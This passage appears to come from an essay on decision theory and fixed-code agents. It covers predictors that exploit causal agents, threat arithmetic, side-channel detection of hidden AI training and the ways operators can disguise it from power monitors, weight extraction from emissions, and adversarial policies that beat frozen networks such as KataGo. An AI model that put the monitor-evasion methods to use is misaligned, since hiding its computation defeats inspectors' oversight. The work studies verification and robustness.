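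If the seller could not predict the agent and chose at random which box to leave empty, the agent's estimate would be correct and it would make $0.50 on average. The seller's ability to predict therefore costs the agent $0.75 on average. Compared with receiving no offer, the agent loses $0.25 on average. This puts it below its security level of $0, which it could have guaranteed by keeping its money.

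Experience doesn't necessarily protect the agent. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar game that a causal agent keeps playing even though it loses every round. No matter how often the agent has lost the Adversarial Offer, its probabilities for the next prediction add up to 1, so one of the boxes still looks worth buying.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the game so that the buyer's loss is guaranteed. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and, on Monday, treats that purchase like any other future event, so it expects to lose $0.25. It therefore pays the $0.20, though it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An evidential agent would also pay on Monday if it knew it would follow causal decision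 theory on Tuesday.

### Replies to the Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller needs very little accuracy, in reply to the possible objection that nobody could predict an agent that really followed causal decision theory. If she is right 51 per cent of the time, she can use $2.02 instead of $3. The agent still expects a profit of at least 1 cent from its better box, but it loses about 1 cent on average. Many people are at least this predictable. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it had lost, out of about 2.2 million. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

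If the agent chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, it would find the money half the time and make $0.50 on average. But causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing the coin, because the expected profit from a random choice is the average of the expected profits from the two boxes, which can't exceed that of the better box. The seller could also empty the boxes if she sees a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so the causal agent would choose a box without it.

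Some causal decision theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to an agent that knows it has made that choice. None of the three choices in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. An agent that knows it will buy one box should expect money in the other, and an agent that knows it will buy neither should expect money in both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, how to choose when no option is ratifiable is an open problem, and not only for causal decision theory.

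In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends a version of causal decision theory on which an option must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right. He thinks the agent should remain undecided, and that it will profit on average if the predictor can't foresee how its indecision will end. If the predictor can foresee this, there is no stable choice. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand the view that no option is rationally permissible or forbidden. This reply is of limited use to an agent with deterministic fixed code, because whatever ends its indecision is also part of the code.

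Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss two further changes to the theory. One is to have the agent follow whatever plan it would have committed to at the start. On Monday, refusing both offers is clearly better than paying $0.20, so the agent avoids the certain loss. But it would still buy a box in the original game, which has only one decision. Its behaviour in other problems could also depend on something trivial, such as whether it had faced a choice about eating a peppermint before a predictor examined it, regardless of what it chose.

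The other change looks more promising. The agent considers several sets of probabilities instead of one, including a set on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is. It judges each option by the probabilities worst for it. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so the agent keeps its money, and it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. However, it no longer maximizes expected utility in the ordinary sense.

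Finally, a defender could say that such games are impossible or irrelevant. *When to take one box, when to take two* raises the possibility that the Adversarial Offer can never arise, but leaves the question open. The 51 per cent version seems easy enough to set up, at least for programs.

Evidential decision theory avoids the Adversarial Offer but is open to a different kind of exploitation. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she got a letter asking for it. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is proof that there are no termites. A causal agent refuses, because paying can't remove them.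 The evidential agent's disposition has no effect on the termites, but it costs her $1,000 whenever the house has none. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a similar case, in which a researcher who can read the source code of a stock-trading program extracts money from it.

### The arithmetic of threats

A counterpart that can predict whether an agent will give in also knows whether a threat is worth making. Suppose that a threatener demands 10 from an agent. If the agent refuses, the threatener always punishes it, which costs the threatener 5 and the agent 20. If the agent yields with probability y, the threatener's expected gain is

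10y − 5(1 − y) = 15y − 5.

The threat is therefore worth making only if y, the agent's chance of yielding, is above one third. If the threatener demands D and loses c by punishing the agent, the threshold is c/(D + c). If the threatener lost 1 instead of 5, the same threat would be worth making against any agent with more than a one in eleven chance of yielding.

Now suppose that 20 per cent of agents always yield to threats and the rest always refuse. A threatener that can't tell them apart would lose 2 per threat on average, so it threatens none of them. If it verifies an agent's disposition, the probability it assigns to that agent yielding changes from 20 per cent to either 0 or 100 per cent. It can then threaten only the agents that yield and take 10 from each, which is an extracted loss.

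The table shows the average payoff for each kind of agent when the threatener can't check its disposition, when a check is right 75 per cent of the time, and when the check is perfect.

| Share that yield | Agent's disposition | No check | 75% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yields | 0 | −7.5 | −10 |
| 20% | Refuses | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 50% | Yields | −10 | −7.5 | −10 |
| 50% | Refuses | −20 | −5 | 0 |

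When half of all agents yield, a threatener that can't check which ones will do so threatens everyone. Verification then mostly helps the agents that refuse, because it spares them the punishment. When yielding is rarer, an imperfect check can hurt even agents that never yield. If 20 of 100 agents would yield, the 75 per cent check correctly flags 15 of them but also wrongly flags 20 that would refuse. By threatening all 35, the threatener gains 150 from those that yield and loses 100 punishing those that refuse, so it makes the threats and punishes 20 agents that it would have left alone without the check.

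A causal agent yields if it is sure that the threatener will punish a refusal, since it would rather lose 10 than 20. It gives no weight to the fact that its readiness to yield attracted the threat.

The threatener's disposition matters just as much. Once the agent has refused, the threatener would lose 5 and gain nothing by punishing it in a single encounter, so a causal threatener wouldn't do it. An agent that knew this would refuse. With these payoffs, the agent yields only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above one half. The threatener therefore has to show that it will carry out the threat, and fixed code that always punishes refusals could help it do so.

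### Rewriting before the prediction

A causal agent that knows it will face Newcomb's problem has good reason to rewrite itself before the predictor examines it. Becoming a program that takes only box B causes the predictor to expect that choice and raises the agent's average winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. By its own reasoning, the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the change.

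Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A causal agent would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, because the commitment would not remove the lesion. But it would commit to taking one box, because the predictor responds to what she expects the agent to do.

After the prediction, the agent no longer has the same reason to rewrite itself, because doing so can't put money in an empty box. Taking only box B would cost it $1,000 whether that box was full or empty. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes how a causal agent would overwrite its code before such a problem, yet would still take both boxes during it and afterwards regret having been a causal agent.

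In the Adversarial Offer, an agent that could rewrite itself before Sunday's prediction would pay up to $0.25 to become a program that never buys. If it could not bind itself until Monday, after the prediction, it would commit to buying one of the boxes on Tuesday, because it would again calculate that this box was worth at least $0.50 more than its price.

Even a self-modifying agent has a weakness if it starts out using causal decision theory. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, such an agent would stop using the theory in future problems but keep using it in those already under way. Suppose a predictor copied the agent's code last year and bases all her predictions on that copy. If the agent rewrites itself today, it will make an exception for her, because today's change can't affect what she copied. She can work this out from the copy, so she will leave box B empty.

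The rewrite also has to last. If a hitchhiker rewrote itself in the desert as an agent that pays, but could change back in the city and still judged each change by its effects, it would change back and keep the $1,000. The driver would have to check for this too. An agent whose fixed code makes it pay is easier to trust, so being unable to change is a handicap only for an agent whose code makes it refuse to pay.

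### Does the theory fail, or does the problem reward irrationality?

Many causal decision theorists don't regard any of this as an objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, they can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take only one when the time comes. On this view, Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Schwarz accepts that most people who take one box leave with a million dollars, while most who take both leave with $1,000. He argues that taking both is still rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one.

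Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor rewards anyone who will predictably take one box, however they reach that decision. They accept that someone could design a problem to reward any particular rule, such as one in which a predictor rewards only agents that follow the rule of choosing whichever action comes first in the alphabet. They also doubt that the correct theory of rational choice would advise agents to abandon that theory as soon as possible. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent's choices can be inconsistent over time in this way.

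The distinction between rewarding a decision and rewarding the method behind it matters little for an agent with fixed, deterministic code, because that code determines both the decision and the method, and the agent did not choose it.

The Adversarial Offer is harder to dismiss as rewarding irrationality than Newcomb's problem is. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent can say that the million was never in the box. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer could have kept its money, but paid for a box it could have expected to regret buying. Also, nobody makes money by offering people Newcomb's problem, but as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, a seller has an obvious incentive to look for causal agents and make them the Adversarial Offer.

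Oesterheld and Conitzer also argue that the inconsistency in the Monday and Tuesday version is worse than the one in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the agent changes its mind because the predictor has already acted and the agent can no longer influence what she puts in the box. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry offers the general defence that each choice should be judged separately, not the sequence as a whole. That may excuse the payment of $0.20, but it doesn't excuse the loss in the original offer, which results from a single choice.

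The two sides disagree about whether taking both boxes is rational, but this makes little difference to someone writing an agent's code before a predictor examines it. Even a causal decision theorist who wanted the agent to do well in Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker would write a program that takes one box and pays the driver.

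## Verification by heat, power and timing

A counterpart without an agent's code or a record of its past choices can still measure the machine that runs the agent. A computer's power draw, heat output and running time all vary with what it is computing. Security engineers call such effects side channels, and the heat in HeatingUp is an example.

The counterpart wants to predict how the agent would act, but side channels show only the machine's current activity. Omega can infer Rob's intentions from the heat Rob gives off only because finding the exploit takes a long computation.

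### Why computing produces heat

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At absolute temperature T, this means that they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 K, or about room temperature, Landauer's bound is

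1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit.

A computer that never discarded information could in principle avoid releasing this heat. Ordinary chips discard information constantly, because many of their basic components turn two input bits into one output bit, and the inputs can't always be worked out from the output.

Real chips also release far more heat than the bound requires. *Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (2021) estimates that one switching operation in CMOS, the standard chip technology, uses about 10<sup>−17</sup> joules, a few thousand times the bound. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a range of 10<sup>−16</sup> to 10<sup>−13</sup> joules for switching a logic gate, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the bound. Fetching a bit from main memory uses about 5 ×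 10<sup>−12</sup> joules, more than a billion times the bound. Estimates of the gap therefore depend heavily on whether they count a single switch or everything a computer does to handle a bit.

Running a chip more slowly doesn't bring its heat down to Landauer's bound. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, measured the heat from erasing a silicon memory cell in which they could count single electrons. They gave each step enough time that speed no longer affected the heat, which still exceeded the bound at every setting. The cell became less efficient as they made errors rarer. They explain that this type of cell cannot start an erasure in thermal equilibrium, so it always wastes energy when it discharges.

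Omega's thermometer depends on this waste. Suppose that finding the exploit means erasing 10<sup>20</sup> bits. A machine at Landauer's bound would release about 0.3 joules, roughly what a resting person gives off in three milliseconds. At 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per bit, the same computation would release 10 million joules, enough to bring 30 litres of water to the boil. Omega could hardly miss that much heat, but it might never notice 0.3 joules. Physics therefore doesn't guarantee that a hard computation will be noticeable, though the chips in use today make it likely.

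### What a trace reveals

A power trace clearly shows when a machine was busy, because power draw responds almost at once. Temperature changes more slowly, since the chip and its heat sink have to warm up, so a thermometer may record several short bursts of work as one.

A verifier can use a clock to put an upper limit on how much an agent has computed. Suppose the exploit takes 10<sup>18</sup> operations to find, and Rob's processor can do at most 10<sup>15</sup> per second. Rob then needs at least 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. If it answers within a minute of first learning about the game, it can't have found the exploit without outside help. AIXItl could fail this test as well as the thermometer test, because it can't answer until it has finished its full search.

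Working out the amount of computation from power is harder than it sounds. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the equation

P = rF + P₀,

where P is the power, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the power used for everything else, such as cooling. A meter outside the chip measures only P. The machine's operator can change r by choosing different numbers to multiply, a different number format or a different voltage.

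Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and honest work uses between 1 and 1.4 joules per unit. The verifier has to accept any total up to 140 joules. If the operator does the declared work at 1 joule per unit, it has 40 joules left, which is enough for 80 hidden units at 0.5 joules each.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, the power trace could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. Real schedules may not reach this upper limit, but they found one that hid at least 0.41 times that maximum. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including a verifier that can re-run the declared work under the conditions it observed, the limit fell to 0.059.

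To identify the computation behind a trace, a verifier needs a model that links the two, and a model built for one device may fail on another. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this with nine types of GPU, the chip that runs most AI programs. They trained classifiers to tell whether a GPU was training an AI model from its built-in counters' readings of power, temperature and other quantities. A classifier trained on one type of data-centre GPU was consistently more than 90 per cent accurate on other data-centre types. Classifiers trained on consumer graphics cards often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, no better than chance.

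### From secret keys to neural networks

Given such a model, an observer can work out a device's secret key from how long its calculations take or how much power it uses. Paul Kocher showed this for timing in 1996, and he, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed it for the power consumption of smart cards in 1999. Some operations were visible in a single power trace, while others could be detected only by comparing many traces statistically. Neither attack depended on a flaw in the mathematics of the encryption, which described only inputs and outputs, much as Hutter's model describes an agent.

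Later researchers applied similar methods to neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, measured the power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing of a device running a simple network. They recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer and the weights (the numbers a network learns in training). Once they knew the structure, they could also recover an input from a single measurement. Maia and Xiao (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, used a $3 sensor near a GPU's power cable to recover the detailed structure of networks running on the GPU.

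More recent methods work from farther away. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the structure of networks from the emissions of five consumer GPUs, from up to 6 metres away and even through a wall. They identified the layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and each layer's settings with 94.0 per cent. Their method needed a large set of labelled training examples, and it recovers a network's structure but not its weights. *Kraken* (2026) describes attacks that infer a network's parameters from its emissions, and reports that they are possible from a distance and through glass.

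A counterpart can infer little about a network's disposition from its structure alone, since two networks with the same layers can behave in opposite ways. But the structure could help the counterpart recognise a publicly available program, which it could then test on its own machine. If a side channel also revealed the weights, that would be much like reading the agent's code, and the counterpart could then use all the methods that depend on having the code, including simulation.

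### Recognising AI training from its power use

Several studies from 2026 try to solve a problem very similar to Omega's. An international agreement might limit training large AI models but allow people to use existing ones. An inspector would then need to know what a company's chips were doing without relying on the company's word.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces of the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200 GPU. The traces covered 17 AI models, both in training and in use, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training stands out mainly because the chip draws less current while updating the model's weights, as it spends much of that step waiting for memory.

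Rahman and Tajdari used a larger and more varied set of 1,404 runs, including hundreds in which they disguised the training. Their classifier detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. Its accuracy fell to 43 per cent on the hardest disguise when it had no examples of that disguise to learn from. The built-in counters also need protection from tampering, because an operator that controls the chip's software could otherwise report false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid this weakness by using a probe that belongs to the inspector.

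Both classifiers learned from examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a detector only on permitted work, using recordings of an H200 that was either idle or running an AI model, and had it flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. Run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

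This check resembles Omega's template in the Precommitment game, and it can reject harmless agents for the same reason. When Kimpson left the idle recordings out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. A harmless agent with unusual fixed code could also trigger false alarms. The monitor can also miss hidden training if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making the reference recordings. This error is harder to notice because it can occur without any false alarms to show that something is wrong.

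These results come from a single chip. An inspector might have access only to the power supply of a whole building, where the signals of many machines mix. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this case in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their detector found at least 96 per cent of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. However, other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off. The simulation has not yet been checked against a real data centre.

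Heat, power and timing may also become less reliable signs of what a machine is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training a model and using it may become harder to tell apart as the two kinds of computation grow more alike. Omega's thermometer would similarly be less useful if cooperating came to need as much computation as exploiting.

### HeatingUp with an unreliable thermometer

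In Soares's game, Omega always knows whether Rob has heated up. The following calculation keeps his payoffs but adds measurement errors. It is an original illustration, not a published result.

Let α be the false-alarm rate, the probability that the thermometer flags a robot that stayed cool. Let β be the detection rate, the probability that it flags one that ran hot. Omega defects after an alarm and otherwise cooperates. A Rob that stays cool and cooperates gets 1 after a false alarm and 2 otherwise, so its average payoff is

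α + 2(1 − α) = 2 − α.

A Rob that exploits gets 1 if the thermometer flags it and 3 if not, for an average of

β + 3(1 − β) = 3 − 2β.

Exploiting is therefore the worse choice when the detection rate β is greater than (1 + α)/2, where α is the false-alarm rate. If α is 10 per cent, the thermometer has to detect more than 55 per cent of hot robots. False alarms raise the required detection rate because they reduce the reward for staying cool.

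Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would easily pass this test, which requires a detection rate of only 51.5 per cent at the classifier's false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. But if an agent could use a disguise that cut the detection rate to 43 per cent without changing the false-alarm rate, it would get 2.14 by exploiting and 1.97 by cooperating. A check that is accurate on average may therefore fail to deter an agent that can choose its disguise.

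An agent with fixed code can't respond to the incentive. The table shows the average payoff for three fixed dispositions when α is 0.1 and β is 0.9.

| Agent's disposition | Chance of an alarm | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stays cool and cooperates | 10% | 1.9 |
| Runs hot and exploits | 90% | 1.2 |
| Runs hot and cooperates | 90% | 1.1 |

The thermometer gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if the agent can choose to stay cool. If AIXItl could change its action but not its temperature, it would do better to exploit, because it would be flagged just as often either way and would gain more whenever it wasn't flagged.

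Now suppose that 30 per cent of the robots Omega meets exploit, and that the rest stay cool and cooperate. Omega gets an average of 1.9 from each cooperator. From each exploiter it gets 1 if the thermometer works and 0 if it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. Its overall average is

0.7 × 1.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.60.

Omega would get 1.40 by trusting everyone and 1.00 by always defecting. With these error rates, using the thermometer is the best of the three policies when exploiters make up between 10 and 90 per cent of the robots. Below that range, Omega loses more to false alarms than it would to exploiters, and above it, too many exploiters go undetected.

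The kind of harm a hot, well-meaning robot suffers also depends on how common exploiters are. With 30 per cent exploiters, an Omega without a thermometer would trust everyone, and the robot would get 2. The thermometer reduces this to 1.1, an extracted loss of 0.9. With 60 per cent exploiters, an Omega without a thermometer would defect against everyone, and the robot would get 1. The thermometer raises this to 1.1, because it sometimes fails to detect the heat. The robot would get 1.9 if it could stay cool, so it still has a forgone gain of 0.8.

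Cooperators that run hot do better when there are many of them. Suppose exploiters still make up 30 per cent of the population, but some cooperators also run hot. Once more than 25 per cent of all robots are hot cooperators, most alarms come from robots that would have cooperated. Omega then does better to ignore the thermometer and trust everyone, so every cooperator gets 2. A fixed-code agent may therefore suffer more from being unusual than from running hot.

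### Reading character from imperfect signs

Philosophers and economists studied uncertain signs of character long before anyone tried to infer a machine's disposition from its temperature. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever benefits it most. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, and otherwise defects. If everyone's disposition were transparent, constrained maximizers would cooperate with one another and exclude the rest, but straightforward maximizers could exploit them if dispositions were completely opaque. Gauthier thought that people are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

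How well people have to judge depends on whom they are likely to meet. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximizer for its own kind and is exploited. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, the averages are

constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

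straightforward: 1 + 2rq.

Constrained maximizers do better than straightforward ones if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is how often they recognise one another, q is how often they are exploited, and r is their share of the population. If half the population is constrained, p has to be more than three times q. If only a tenth is, p has to be more than 11 times q. A few constrained maximizers among many straightforward ones may therefore do badly even if they are good at judging others' dispositions. Gauthier's argument is about which disposition it is rational to adopt, so it can guide the designer of a fixed-code agent but not the agent itself, which cannot change its disposition.

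The economist Robert Frank asked in 1987 whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. A conscience makes cheating unpleasant, which can cost its owner money. But it may also show in involuntary signs, such as a blush, and attract honest partners. Frank's model allows for cases where checking these signs takes effort, which prevents honest people from completely replacing dishonest ones.

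Suppose that inspecting partners lowers a player's payoff by 0.4 and allows cooperators to find one another. With the same payoffs as before, a cooperator that inspects gets 2 − 0.4, or 1.6. A cooperator that trusts its partner without inspecting gets 2h on average, where h is the share of cooperators. Inspecting therefore gives a higher payoff only if h is below 80 per cent. Defectors are then left with one another and get 1, so cooperators become more common. Above 80 per cent, nobody inspects, so defectors get 1 more than cooperators and become more common. The population settles at about 80 per cent cooperators. If inspection lowered the payoff by only 0.1, it would settle at 95 per cent.

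Some defectors survive here for the same reason as in the earlier game, where Alice could pay to simulate her assistant. In Frank's model, honesty must also be visible, so an honest agent whose fixed code gives off the wrong signs ends up among the defectors.

Game theorists normally assume that if one player changes its strategy, the other player's strategy stays the same. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) develop a more general theory in which a player may believe that the other would notice the change and change its own strategy in response. They find that translucent players can achieve much better outcomes than opaque ones.

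*Translucent Players* (2016) applies the idea to social dilemmas by assigning a probability to the other player detecting a switch. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma intend to cooperate, and each believes that the other would detect a switch to defection with probability δ and would then defect too. Each player gets 2 by cooperating and an average of 3 − 2δ by switching, so each has a reason to cooperate if δ is more than one half. The same condition deters exploitation in the noisy version of HeatingUp when there are no false alarms.

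The theory explains cooperation by what players believe would happen if they switched. A deterministic agent with fixed code never switches, but its designer can ask what would happen if it ran a different program.

### Whether commitment survives noise

Detecting a player's choice most of the time may not be enough to make a commitment work. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in observing the choice eliminates the advantage of committing first.

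The earlier row and column game shows why. The row player gains by visibly committing to Down, because the column player then goes Right and the row player gets 3 instead of 2. Suppose instead that the column player sees the row player's choice correctly only 99 per cent of the time. If the column player is certain that the row player chose Down, it will treat any sign of Up as an error and still go Right. The row player can foresee this, so it will choose Up and get 4. Therefore, if neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is Up and Left, which gives the row player 2, the same as if the column player could not see its choice.

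Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. They showed that his game always has another equilibrium, in which the players randomise and, when the noise is small, the outcome is close to the one under perfect observation. In the row and column game, with signals that are 99 per cent accurate, the row player chooses Down 99 per cent of the time. The column player goes Right whenever it sees Down, and about half the time when it sees Up. An apparent Up is equally likely to be real or an error, so the column player has no reason to ignore it. The row player averages about 2.99 and so keeps nearly all the value of its commitment.

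Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of which equilibrium people would play favours their own. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on 120 economics students in Berlin. The first mover could commit by choosing an action that was profitable only if the second mover saw it and responded. There were 20 pairs for each level of noise, and the students changed partners after every round. The table shows how many of the 20 first movers chose to commit.

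| Chance of a wrong signal | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

When the noise was high, the first-round results fit Bagwell's prediction fairly well, since most first movers gave up their advantage. But as first movers gained experience, they increasingly chose to commit despite the noise. Huck and Müller concluded that their evidence favoured van Damme and Hurkens. They suspected that the students in the group without noise became bored with such a simple game, and that some changed their choice just for variety. The experiment was small and lasted only a few rounds, but it gives little support to the claim that slight noise makes commitment worthless in practice.

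The cost of observation may be as serious a problem as noise. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first mover leads to the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. If the second mover already knows what the first will do, it has no reason to pay to look, so the first mover has no reason to keep its commitment. This result also depends on the setting. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) studied contests in which the second mover chooses how precise a signal to pay for, and found an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

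Bagwell's argument also applies to the unreliable thermometer. If Omega's threat to defect against hot robots keeps every robot cool, every alarm is false. Omega would then get 2 by ignoring the alarm and 1 by defecting. Unless Omega has bound itself to respond to alarms, Rob can expect it to ignore them and will exploit Omega.

The game has an equilibrium in which both players randomise, as in van Damme and Hurkens's reply. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, Rob exploits 10 per cent of the time and Omega defects after about 59 per cent of alarms. Rob's average payoff is 1.94 and Omega's is 1.80, so they keep most of the gain from cooperation. If both kinds of error fall to 1 per cent, Rob exploits only 1 per cent of the time.

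This difficulty comes from false alarms, not missed detections. If the thermometer never flagged a cool robot, an alarm would prove that Rob had run hot to find the exploit, so Omega would want to defect even without binding itself. Rob would then have a reason to stay cool as long as the thermometer detected more than half of hot robots.

The difficulty also disappears if Omega is uncertain enough about which program it faces. Bagwell's second mover ignores the signal because it is already sure what the first mover chose. If 30 per cent of robots have fixed code that exploits, and the rest stay cool and cooperate, about 79 per cent of alarms come from exploiters. Omega then does best to defect after every alarm, even if it hasn't committed to doing so.

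## Evidence from trained systems with frozen weights

Many AI systems in use today come close to being fixed-code agents. Most are neural networks whose weights developers usually leave unchanged between releases. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out that this makes sense for safety-critical systems, where developers test a model and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults.

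Because the weights are frozen, anyone who can download a model, or pay to use it, can also rehearse moves against an identical copy at little risk. A counterpart that doesn't know which model it faces might be able to identify a public one from the electromagnetic emissions of the chip running it.

Suppose a seller is about to bargain with a customer's AI agent and can run a copy of the same model. She offers the copy an item at three prices, 100 times each. It accepts $80 every time, $90 in 90 trials and $100 in 20. The item costs her $60, so her average profit per offer would be $20, $27 or $8, and she asks the agent for $90. If she would otherwise have asked for the safer price of $80, the customer pays $10 more whenever the agent accepts, which is an extracted loss.

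But the copy shares only the agent's weights. A language model's reply also depends on the text it has received, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any notes it has saved. If the copy accepts $90 but the customer has told the real agent never to pay more than $85, a seller who asks for $90 will lose the sale. Rehearsing with a copy therefore reveals a language model's disposition only if the counterpart can guess this text well enough. The game-playing programs in the clearest experiments have no private instructions, so a copy reveals far more about them.

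### An attacker that wins by falling over

A frozen opponent turns a two-player game into a problem for one player. Let T(s, a, b) describe what happens in situation s if the attacker does a and its opponent does b. If the opponent always draws b from the same rule π(s), the attacker faces

T(s, a, π(s)),

which it can influence only through its own action a. It can then use ordinary trial-and-error learning to look for a best response.

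Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against simulated robots controlled by frozen networks. Other researchers had trained those networks for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of one another. Each attacker could see its opponent's actions but not the opponent's weights, and it trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as long as the opponent had.

In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. The attacker controls the blocker, which learned to collapse into a contorted heap. It never stands up, yet the runner usually falls over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues also tested a runner that couldn't see the blocker's position. The table shows how often the runner lost.

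| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

The attacker therefore wins because the frozen network reacts badly to the sight of it, not because it blocks well. The runner does better when it can't see the attacker, like the evidential agent who would pay for a blindfold. Strangeness alone doesn't explain the result, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games.

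Compared with an ordinary blocker's results, rehearsal lowered the runner's win rate by 39 percentage points, which counts as an extracted loss. But in a sumo game where falling over means losing, attackers did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three humanoid networks, and they had little success against four-legged robots.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. But when they froze the retrained runner and trained a new attacker against it, the new attacker won at least as often as the first had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

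### The attack on KataGo

The robots were clumsy, so their failures might only have shown that they needed more training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried a similar attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The attacker played against a frozen copy and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies when looking ahead.

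The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. Trained with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo, it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a handwritten rule, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker with about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures all of it. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

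The table shows how the second attacker did against KataGo without the handwritten rule. The number of search steps measures how far KataGo looks ahead.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 search steps per move already make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo can't come from general skill at Go.

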